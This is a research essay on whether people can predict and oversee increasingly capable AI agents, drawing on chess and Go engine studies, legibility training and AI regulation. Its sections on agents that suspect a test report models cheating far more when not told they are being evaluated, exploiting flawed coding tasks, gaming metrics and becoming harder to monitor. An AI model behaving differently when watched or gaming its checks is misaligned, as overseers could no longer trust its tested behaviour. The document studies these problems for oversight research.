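A swap test works without correct answers. Researchers score the forecasts people made for one agent against another agent's actions in the same situations. If the forecasts for engine A match A's moves 62 percent of the time and engine B's moves 60 percent of the time, the forecasters have shown very little knowledge specific to A. Mayne and colleagues similarly swapped explanations between models.

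Task difficulty can also distort the curve, particularly outside games, because people tend to give harder tasks to more capable agents. Suppose forecasters correctly predict 80 percent of any agent's choices in easy tasks and 40 percent in hard ones. If four fifths of a weak agent's tasks are easy, forecasters correctly predict 72 percent of its choices. If only one fifth of a strong agent's tasks are easy, forecasters correctly predict 48 percent. Predictability seems to fall by 24 points, even though the two agents are equally predictable at each level of difficulty.

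Researchers can correct for task difficulty by comparing agents on equally difficult tasks. They should measure difficulty before the agents act, for example by the share of people outside the study who find the best action. This measure won't distinguish among decisions that nearly everyone gets wrong. In chess, an alternative is the search depth at which an independent engine settles on its final choice, though deep searches take much more computing time. Carlson needed about 15 times as much to search 21 plies instead of 14.

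### Temperature, options and the size of an action

Language models usually have a temperature setting, which controls how random their choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its unmodified probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely actions, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. Sampling at a temperature *T* above 0 raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

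The table shows this effect for an agent that chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The forecaster knows these probabilities and never changes the forecast.

| Temperature | Probability of the likeliest action (top-1 agreement) | Average surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.30 |
| 2 | 47% | 1.57 |

A change in temperature can take an agent from fairly unpredictable to perfectly predictable without any change in what it has learned. Researchers should use one temperature for all the agents they compare, preferably the one people use in practice. Chess engines can have the same problem. Monroe and colleagues note that no model could predict all of Leela's moves in its training games, because Leela chooses them partly at random and many positions have several best moves.

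The number of options matters because a random guess is right half the time with two options but only 5 percent of the time with 20. Newer software agents often have more tools than older ones. Going from 4 tools to 16 raises the surprise of a uniform guess from 2 bits to 4, so an agent may look less predictable just because it has more tools. Giving every agent the same tools prevents this. When that isn't possible, the completeness score helps because it compares the agent with random choice and with people who have the same options.

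More capable agents may also do more in a single action. Suppose an older agent fixes a bug with ten commands, each with a surprise of 0.5 bits, and a newer one writes a single script that does the same ten things. If the script is as hard to foresee as the ten commands together, its surprise is 5 bits. Surprise per action has then risen tenfold while surprise per task has stayed the same, so a study of software agents should report both.

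### Human records that contain engine moves

A human model is only as human as its training data. Carlson looked up every account in the Lichess data used for Matilda and found 1,127 that Lichess labels as engines and 1,777 that it had flagged for breaking its rules, which Carlson treats as cheats. Together they made more than a fifth of the moves in the unfiltered data. The problem was concentrated at the top:

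| Rating | Moves by engine or flagged accounts |
|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 12–42% |
| 2900–3000 | 59–77% |
| 3000 and above | 76–98% |

(The figures are ranges because Carlson drew several samples from the Lichess records.)

A model of human play trained on data that includes engine moves would make engines look far too predictable. Suppose people rated above 3000 play a certain quiet move 10 percent of the time, engines play it 90 percent of the time, and engines account for 80 percent of the records. The model will assign the move a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent. When an engine plays the move, the measured surprise will be 0.43 bits, compared with 3.32 bits under a model of real people. The error is largest for the best players, whose forecasts matter most for judging whether even top humans can anticipate an engine.

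McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg described the Lichess database as "virtually entirely" made up of genuine human games. Carlson's audit is consistent with this, as it found essentially no engine accounts among club players rated 1000 to 2500. It therefore gives no reason to distrust the original Maia networks, which were trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1999.

Carlson removed the suspect accounts from both the training and the test data. This doesn't remove cheaters Lichess has missed, and it leaves little data on elite players. Ten of the 105 players in the top band of the test set made 39 percent of that band's moves. Games played in person under supervision would be a useful check. Studies outside chess need a similar check, since a participant could ask a chatbot for a forecast and submit the answer as their own.

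### People learn from the machines

Even genuine human data can go out of date, because people copy and learn from AI. The best evidence comes from Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, covering only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI.

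The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to find the best move in each position and estimate how much the professional's move reduced the chance of winning. A move that didn't reduce it scored 100, and one that reduced it by 3 percentage points scored 97. Professionals improved little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and then improved sharply.

Players also began to depart from known move sequences earlier in the game. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. Before superhuman AI, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, so the gap almost disappeared.

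Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 percent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though 99 percent of games had already left every recorded sequence by move 21. This suggests that some players learned part of the reasoning behind AI moves, which would help them predict moves in positions they had never studied. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the novelty and whether the novelty caused the improvement.

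Later work supports the idea that people have come to play more like the machines. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used KataGo to measure how closely control of one part of the board is tied to control of the others. These ties grew stronger in professional games after AI arrived, and games between engines now score about the same on this measure as modern professional games, or only slightly higher. The paper also cites research showing that players have converged on fewer patterns, and that professional openings changed quickly after AlphaGo and then settled.

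A Go program from 2017 may be more predictable to professionals today than it was when it appeared. Nobody seems to have measured by how much. Shin and colleagues report that professionals chose KataGo's move about 40 percent of the time, but they give that figure only for the whole period, not separately for the years before and after AlphaGo.

Carlson's Go experiments used a version of KataGo that imitates human players and takes a player's rank and the year as inputs. Using it to score how predictable one engine's moves are, first with the year set to 2015 and then to 2025, would show how much of any change in predictability came from changes in how people play. In other fields, researchers can train one model of human choices on records from before people had access to the AI and another on recent records.

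### Agents that suspect a test

A study can observe an agent only while testing it, and the agent may behave differently at other times. Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term evaluation invariance for how far a system's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

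Whether an agent suspects a test matters less for predictability than whether the suspicion changes its behaviour. An agent that always suspects a test but acts the same anyway causes no problem for forecasters. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, its Claude Mythos 5.2 model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. As cheema points out, that figure doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

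*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured how models' behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested. The task offered a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added sentence said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The results come from a single task, and peralice describes them as very tentative.

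If the rates without the sentence also held in ordinary use, a forecaster who had watched only announced tests would expect Fable 5.2 to cheat 7 percent of the time, when the true rate was 34 percent. The forecaster's average surprise would be 1.37 bits, compared with 0.92 for someone who knew the true rate. For Fable 5.1, the difference would be less than 0.01 bits, so what people learn from tests would remain useful even though the older model cheats more.

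Researchers can give agents each task with and without a sentence announcing a test, then check whether forecasts based on one version hold for the other. They can also make the test harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The models did about as well as chance at telling the simulated transcripts from real ones. Newer models may be better at this, so researchers would need to repeat the check for every agent they test. Researchers can also search an agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

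### Training to the test

If developers reward an agent for choosing actions to which a particular model of human behavior assigns high probability, the agent will learn to match that model's predictions, including its mistakes. For example, Maia-3's predictions for players rated above 2600 sometimes change with the rating in ways its training data don't support. An engine trained to match them would copy these quirks and score very well, but real grandmasters would find it no easier to predict.

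An agent can also behave well on only one kind of test, even if nobody deliberately trained it for that test. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments in peralice's benchmark, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task from another benchmark.

A second test that the developers never see is a strong protection, if it uses different tasks and a human model that another team built on different data. Suppose training lowers the average surprise of an agent's choices from 2.0 bits to 1.4 under the public model, but only from 2.0 to 1.9 under the hidden one. Only a sixth of the apparent improvement carried over to the hidden test. Forecasts from real people are an even better check, because the agent has had no chance to learn those people's particular errors.

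### A study that deals with these problems

A chess study could start with eight versions of Leela saved at different points in one training run, all using the same amount of search. Using versions of the same program helps avoid confusing the effects of capability with those of design. Researchers can measure the versions' strength on a common scale by having them play each other. Monroe and colleagues did this with 200 games between each pair of programs they compared. A second series could use one network with increasing amounts of search.

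The forecasters would be a fixed panel of perhaps 60 people, with 20 rated near 1200, 20 near 1800 and 20 near 2400. A frozen model of human play, set to the same three ratings, would also make forecasts. Beforehand, the researchers would check that the model's training data excludes engine accounts and note the years it covers. Each person would predict moves by all eight versions in a random order, without labels or feedback. The researchers would ask participants to predict what the engine will play, not what they would play themselves, and would pay them more for a lower log loss. Half the sessions would take place in person so that nobody in those sessions could consult an engine.

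All eight versions would choose moves in two sets of positions. The first set would come from human games, excluding openings and forced moves. The second would come from the versions' own games, and each version would choose moves in the others' positions as well as its own. The researchers would sort all the positions by difficulty using a separate engine such as Stockfish, then compare versions within each difficulty level. They would run each version at least ten times per position to separate the randomness in its choices from the forecaster's error.

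Researchers would calculate the confidence intervals using each game, rather than each move, as the unit. Suppose a version plays 50 games with 40 scored moves each, and forecasters get half of the 2,000 moves right. If the moves were independent, the 95 percent interval would extend about 2.2 percentage points either side of 50 percent. But if results within a game have a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 2.95 times as large (1 + 39 × 0.05), and the interval widens to 3.8 points either side. Adding games narrows the interval much faster than adding moves from each game. To estimate the uncertainty in the curve, researchers can resample whole games and whole forecasters thousands of times and measure how much the curve changes.

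The same plan would work for software agents with a few changes. Researchers would compare models of different sizes from one developer, with the same tools and temperature, and calculate the intervals using whole tasks instead of games as the unit. Forecasters would read the record of a task up to a certain point and predict the next action from a list of categories set in advance. Half the tasks would include a sentence announcing a test, and the researchers would keep some tasks secret for use with later models.

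## Can a strong agent be kept predictable, and at what cost?

Chess engines often play a strange move where an ordinary one would do just as well. Nothing in their training favours the ordinary move, so designers who want a predictable engine have to add an incentive, such as a penalty for departing from a model of human play.

### Putting a price on surprise

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the agent a single objective that combines strength with closeness to people. It chooses the policy *p* that maximises

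Σ p(a) v(a) − λ KL(p‖q),

where *v*(*a*) is the expected value of action *a*, such as the chance of winning after it, and *q*(*a*) is the probability that the human model gives it. The divergence uses natural logarithms here, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

Since v(a) = λ ln exp(v(a)/λ), both terms fit into one sum:

−λ Σ p(a) ln { p(a) / [q(a) exp(v(a)/λ)] }.

Let Z be the sum of q(a) exp(v(a)/λ) over all actions, and let p\*(a) = q(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Z. The objective then equals λ ln Z − λ KL(p‖p\*). The first term doesn't depend on p, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when p = p\*. The best policy therefore gives each action a probability proportional to its human probability times exp(v(a)/λ).

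Suppose people play a natural capture 90 percent of the time and a quiet retreat 10 percent of the time. The capture gives a 50 percent chance of winning and the retreat 60 percent.

| λ | Agent captures | Agent retreats | Chance of winning | Average surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 51.2% | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | 6% | 94% | 59.4% | 3.14 |

λ works like an exchange rate. For the agent to be equally likely to play two moves, the less expected one must be worth 0.69λ more for each extra bit of surprise. That comes to 35 percentage points of winning chance per bit when λ is 0.5, and 1.4 points when it is 0.02.

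Even a small λ discourages surprising moves that gain little or nothing. If the retreat were better by only half a point, an engine built only to win would always play it, while the agent with λ = 0.02 would play it 12 percent of the time. When two moves are equally good, as with AlphaZero's odd pawn push in a drawn endgame and the alternatives to it, the agent can choose the one people expect without weakening its play.

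### Better play and better agreement at once

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search, which approximately solves a similar problem with the divergence taken in the other direction. The search scores moves by their estimated value plus a bonus for moves to which the human network assigns high probability. A constant controls the size of the bonus, and a larger constant keeps the program's play closer to that of people.

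The chess network was the original Maia for players rated 1900 to 1999, and the Go network was trained on professional games. Each search covered 50 continuations. The table shows how each network with search scored against the same network without it, counting a draw as half a win.

| Constant | Human chess moves matched | Chess score | Professional Go moves matched | Go score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
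| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

As the constant falls from 10 to 2, the programs become stronger and more like people. Extra strength reduces their agreement with people only when the constant is below 2. Maia's developers found that search made its predictions worse, but they used a standard engine's settings, which gave the human network too little influence.

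Search probably helps because strong players calculate too, and a network that only imitates their moves doesn't learn to do so. In line with this, the best setting added 0.2 points of accuracy for players rated in the 1100s and 1.1 points for those in the 1900s. Search also helped more in slower games, where people have time to think. Even without search, the newer Maia-3 of Monroe and colleagues matches more human moves than any of these chess programs, so some of the gain may have come from making up for weaknesses in the old networks.

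These programs were catching up with people rather than overtaking them. Jacob and colleagues estimate that the 1900 network alone plays hundreds of rating points below the players it imitates, so a program that scores 88 percent against it may only have closed that gap. They also tested KataGo networks that learned without human games and ranged from upper-amateur to superhuman strength. These matched only 35 to 43 percent of professional moves, compared with 58.5 percent for the best human-guided program.

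More search also weakens the human influence unless somebody adjusts the constant. In Jacob and colleagues' approximation, the effective λ is roughly the constant divided by the square root of the number of continuations searched. An engine that searches 5,000 continuations instead of 50 therefore has a λ one tenth as large. A developer who bought a faster computer could make the engine less predictable without changing its settings.

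### When other players have to cooperate

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. Players rarely win without help from others, but in the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to work out one another's intentions from their moves.

Jacob and colleagues built an agent that considers, for each player, up to 30 of the actions that a model of human play rates most likely. It then looks for policies in which every player balances reward against divergence from human play, with λ setting the weight on divergence. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as high. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5 percent higher than search with no human penalty and was about 6 percent more accurate. This small penalty made the agent stronger,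 probably because it played alongside agents that had learned from people.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) extended the idea from planning to training. Its example of what can go wrong without human data is DORA, an earlier agent that was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played poorly in the seven-player game with agents other than copies of itself. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA predicted only 29 percent of human orders. Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, combined strategic planning with a language model and reached human level in the full game, where players negotiate.

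Predictability may leave an agent's performance unchanged, or even improve it, when success depends on others anticipating what the agent will do. It has no such benefit in chess, because an opponent who foresees a move can prepare for it.

### Thinking longer where people do

Allie, the chess model built by Zhang and colleagues, is designed to match its opponent's strength. It searches an average of 50 continuations, with the number proportional to the time it predicts a human would take. Its move probabilities and its estimates of who is winning both come from human games.

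Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of the program in 7,483 online blitz games against 2,412 people. For each group of opponents, they compared the rating implied by the program's results with the opponents' average rating.

| Program | Average gap in rating points | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Original Maia, closest network | 146 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 2136 |
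| Allie, same search on every move | 80 | 2318 |
| Allie, search matched to human thinking time | 49 | 2528 |

The last two versions did the same amount of search on average and matched human moves equally often, but the one that searched more where people think longer was 210 points stronger against the strongest opponents. Compared with the version without search, Allie gained almost 400 points against these players without matching human moves any less often, although it only reached their level.

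According to Carlson, KataGo can blend a network that imitates people into its superhuman search, so that it plays in a human style. Allie's search relies on human judgement at every stage, whereas KataGo's can draw on knowledge that no human game contains. KataGo is therefore better suited to measuring how much strength a program loses by staying predictable above human level. Researchers could increase the human network's influence step by step and record how much weaker the program becomes.

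### Playing for a weaker partner

A supervisor may also have to take over from an agent halfway through a task. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested a chess version of this problem by pairing strong engines with Maia 1100, which plays like a weak amateur. They used two team games:

- In the tag-team game, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult.
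- In "hand and brain", the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses the move.

The opposing team always consisted of Leela and another copy of Maia 1100. This version of Leela was small but superhuman, with an estimated rating of about 3050. Hamade and colleagues built three engines to challenge Leela. "Tree" adds search to Maia itself. "Expector" uses models of the other players to find the move that gives the best position two plies later, allowing for every result of the coin flips. "Attuned" is Leela after further training on 10,000 team games.

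| Strong partner | Tag-team score | Hand-and-brain score | Score alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

(The scores alone are for the tag-team versions.)

All three engines beat Leela in the team games, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. Leela was a poor partner because it chose moves that were good only if somebody equally strong played the next one. The engines' weakness alone doesn't explain their success, because a team of two Maias did badly. In the tag-team games between Leela and Expector, Expector's own moves reduced its winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16, but its partner's moves lost only 3.37 points, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by Leela's partner. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura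 has described doing the same in hand and brain, choosing moves that suit a weaker partner over the best ones.

Much of Expector's advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. A version that only set traps scored 62.5 percent, while one that only helped its partner scored 57 percent. The 57 percent figure is the better guide to what a supervisor would gain from a compatible agent.

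The Attuned engine is the most direct example of the trade-off. When Hamade and colleagues left Maia's moves out of its training, its score playing alone against Leela rose from 12.5 to 36.5 percent, a gain of roughly 240 rating points by the usual formula, but its tag-team score fell from 55 to 52 percent.

Expector also didn't work equally well with every partner. It still did well with models of 23 individual players, scoring a median of 53.3 percent. With a weakened Stockfish that was as strong as Maia 1100 but played differently, it scored only 44 percent. All the partners were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how much real players would benefit.

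### Solutions that people can check

Training a language model to be more accurate can make its solutions harder for people to check, a problem related to unpredictability. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model to solve grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that these judges made nearly twice as many errors as they did on less optimised solutions.

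The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, in a game with a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on examples that included the prover's latest misleading solutions.

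By the end of training, people could check the model's helpful solutions just as well as those it wrote before training, and it solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference the legibility tax. They warn that their measurement may exaggerate it, because the model had to use the same text both to find the answer and to justify it.

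Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first train a solver purely for correctness, then leave it unchanged and train a second model to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. This could avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training one model to be both correct and checkable, but it doesn't make the solver any more predictable. A translated solution can be valid yet bear no relation to how the solver found the answer, so it may be little help in predicting what the solver will do next.

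Training also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that some verifiers are too weak to check the work, though they can't rule out badly chosen settings. If they are right, giving up more performance won't always make an agent's work legible once the agent is far enough ahead of its checker.

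### Above human level

The formula for human-regularised search suggests that an agent better than any person will give up strength when the best move is one people rarely play. In the earlier example with λ at 0.02, the retreat raises the chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. If people play the retreat one time in ten, the agent plays it 94 percent of the time. If they play it one time in 10,000, the odds Google DeepMind gave of a person playing AlphaGo's move 37, the agent plays it less than 2 percent of the time and gives up nearly the whole improvement.

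The loss also has a limit. An agent that always took the best action would incur a penalty of λ ln(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability that a person would choose that action. The agent's actual policy does at least as well on the combined objective, so it can't fall short of the best action's value by more than that penalty. With λ at 0.02, the limit is 1.4 percentage points when half of all people would find the best move, and 18 points when one in 10,000 would. Jacob and colleagues prove a similar bound for two-player zero-sum games.

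Even a superhuman agent may therefore be able to stay predictable on average without losing much strength. Where several chess moves are almost equally good, an engine that chose the most human of them would surprise people less often and hardly play any worse. The agent loses more by being predictable when it finds a good option that people miss. In those decisions, a low λ lets it surprise people, while a high λ makes it give up the advantage that was the reason for using it.

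The penalty is also most sensitive to the human model's estimates for rare moves, which are its least reliable. A network can estimate fairly well how often people make a common move, but it has little evidence for telling a one-in-10,000 move from a one-in-a-million move. With λ at 0.02, that difference alone changes the required improvement by 9 percentage points. An engine held close to Maia-3's unreliable predictions for elite players would lose more strength, because it would give up good moves to match the model's errors.

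## What would a rule requiring predictable or legible AI have to measure?

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The clerk supervising it wants to know whether it will pay a particular invoice today. A colleague who sees it postpone several payments wants to work out its aim, which might be to keep enough cash for wages. An auditor wants to follow its reasons for refusing an invoice, and the owner mainly wants to be sure it can't empty the account. A rule that demands "predictable" or "transparent" AI could be meant for any of these people, and each needs a different test.

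| Requirement | Reference person | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| People can foresee the action | The clerk, a trained operator | Clerks give each possible action a probability before the agent acts, and testers calculate the average surprise |
| People can infer the goal | A colleague who hasn't seen the agent's instructions | Colleagues watch the agent's first few actions and pick its goal from a list |
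| People can follow the reasoning | The auditor, an expert | Auditors look for errors in the agent's written reasoning, including some that testers planted |
| People can bound the outcome | The owner, who relies on an engineer's advice | Engineers try to make the agent cross a stated limit and count how often it does |

Robotics researchers call the second requirement legibility. An agent can meet one requirement and fail another. If it always pays on the due date, the clerk can foresee every payment without knowing why the agent chose that policy.

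Bounds are hard to establish by testing alone. If the agent handles 3,000 test payments without crossing a limit, testers can be 95 percent confident that it would cross the limit in fewer than about 0.1 percent of similar payments (3 divided by the number of test payments). A company that makes 200,000 payments a year could still see up to about 200 violations. Putting the limit in the bank's software is safer, because the software can reject a payment whatever the agent decides. The limit should cover each supplier's daily total, because an agent could get around a limit on single payments by splitting them.

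A rule should test the people who will have to act on their predictions of the AI agent's choices. A treasury expert may foresee payments by the agent that baffle a clerk, but that is little help if the clerk has to stop a bad payment.

### What existing texts require

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 13 requires that organisations using a system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its capacities and limits, notice unexpected performance, interpret the output, and override or stop the system.

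Most of this concerns output the system has already produced. Overseers can notice unexpected performance only if they already have expectations, but neither article requires anyone to test whether those expectations are accurate. The reference person is a trained operator, because the Act separately requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training.

Neither article applies yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products, and explains that the delay should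 give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the law's requirements into working procedures. Those standards would be a natural place for a forecasting test.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons mostly sets bounds on a weapon's behavior. Tests must show that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt to it. It must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. An operator could therefore be confident about where and when the weapon will attack without knowing which target it will attack first.

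A United Nations Group of Governmental Experts has spent years discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems. Its *Rolling text* (2025) characterises them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The group's July 2026 draft had two provisions on predictability. One set a bound on outcomes by prohibiting the use of these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law of armed conflict requires. The other required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which is closer to requiring that people can foresee the weapons' actions and follow their reasoning.

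The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls both provisions of the July draft essential and argues that together they put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. It also supports testing in realistic and variable environments.

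One of the ICRC's additional proposals would restrict these weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would make outcomes easier to foresee without changing how the weapon makes decisions. A tank is much less likely to become a protected civilian object before the weapon strikes than a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning, which may already be back in civilian use.

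Governments disagreed about how much predictability to require. In a transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore noted that some delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard the draft set. Australia and Singapore wanted "adequately" or a similar word before "predictable", while the United Kingdom preferred "sufficiently". The UK added that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. The proposed qualifiers imply that predictability is a matter of degree, but they don't specify how much is enough or how to measure it.

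There was also no agreement on who must be able to understand the system. The UK wanted the systems to be explainable to people who make decisions about their development as well as their use, but a developer may understand a weapon that the soldier using it does not. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats the user's functional understanding as a key component of meaningful human control.

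On 3 September, the group's chair presented a revised draft that kept the contested terms and added clarifications. In another United Nations transcript, he explained that the text now requires that a system can be understood, because understanding itself is difficult to ensure. Testers can find out whether users understand a system by questioning the people who operate it today, but to find out whether users could understand it, they have to train people first and then see how well they predict what the system will do.

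The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, as the chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee. Türkiye agreed to join the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting. On 21 November, countries decided to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Drafting therefore starts from the agreed September report.

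A developer can also set requirements for its own models. In the constitution it published in January 2026 to guide the training of its Claude models, Anthropic asks for predictable conduct in places. It wants Claude to have a strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways, even when its ethical reasoning reaches unusual conclusions. It also wants Claude to behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, and to be open about its reasoning with the people it works for. However, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, though it accepts that rules make behaviour more predictable. It uses firm rules to limit what Claude may do in a few cases where mistakes would be especially serious. The constitution includes no test of whether people can foresee what Claude will do.

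### Readable reasoning

A rule could instead require an agent to write down its reasoning in a form people can follow. Legibility needs to be measured separately from predictability, because a reader may follow every step of an argument whose conclusion they would not have predicted.

Testers can grade the reasoning directly. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model score reasoning for legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. If the payments agent writes "the invoice matches the order, so I will pay it today", the reasoning is legible. But if the agent paid early to get a discount that it never mentioned, the coverage is poor.

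Neither score shows that the written reasons caused the action. A counterfactual test can check this. If the agent wrote that it paid early because of a discount, it should normally stop paying early when the discount is removed. Testers can also measure how long auditors take to find planted errors, which is closer to the auditors' real job than a readability score from a language model.

A single legibility score wouldn't show whether an agent's reasoning is good enough for each stage of oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three stages where readable reasoning can help: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A monitor may have seconds to read each step, whereas an investigator can spend days on one decision but needs a complete record. The UK made a similar point at the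 United Nations, explaining that "traceable" usually refers to being able to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could get worse. The institute reported in December 2026 that several of the properties monitoring depends on are already weakening, so a rule that relies on readable reasoning should require new measurements for every version of a model and have another safeguard behind it. Developers should also be wary of rewarding a model for high legibility scores, since it might learn to write clear reasoning that has less to do with how it decides.

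### Should there be a minimum score?

A threshold on human predictability would define "adequately predictable" in a way that two independent testers could check. It would also make surprise a more useful warning. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments, five of which are wrong, and all five surprise the clerk. If only 20 payments surprise the clerk in total, a quarter of the surprises are real errors and each is worth investigating. If 300 do, one surprise in 60 is an error, and the clerk will probably stop investigating them. In the weapons talks, Ukraine's delegate argued more generally that any responsible user or commander must want a system to be predictable.

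One objection is that a threshold would penalise useful novelty. An agent might hold an invoice because the new bank details match a pattern of fraud that no clerk has noticed. The company wants a capable agent to do this, but it raises the average surprise. To meet a strict threshold, a developer might train the agent to pay such invoices, as the clerks expect, and the company would lose money.

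Developers could also train agents to score well on the metric. The easiest way is to make the agent do the same thing every time, since an agent that always holds the invoice and asks a clerk is perfectly predictable, though nearly useless. A minimum standard of performance would rule out such an agent, but secret test cases alone would not. The company might also raise the score by training its clerks. That would be a real improvement, because the clerks could then foresee more of what the agent does.

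An agent can be predictable on average and still make a few dangerous choices that nobody expected, which is the most serious problem for supervisors. A predictability threshold that applies only to high-stakes decisions would address this and leave the agent free to find better ways of doing routine work. But someone would have to define "high stakes" in advance, and many small decisions can add up to a large loss.

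A rule could also let the agent do something unusual as long as it gives notice and waits for approval. Testers would then measure how many of its surprising actions the agent announced, and whether it did what it had announced. They should also count the notices, because people who receive hundreds a day will approve them without reading them. This approach is impractical when a decision can't wait, as with a weapon that intercepts incoming missiles.

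Bounds preserve the most freedom, because they require only what Bellot and colleagues call weak predictability, but people have to think of the dangers beforehand. Bounds therefore work well for payments, where a company can list most of the ways to lose money from a bank account, and much less well for open-ended research. Holding an agent close to human choices does the most harm in the rare cases where the agent has seen something people missed. That is a reason to rely on bounds and notice before setting a strict threshold for every decision.

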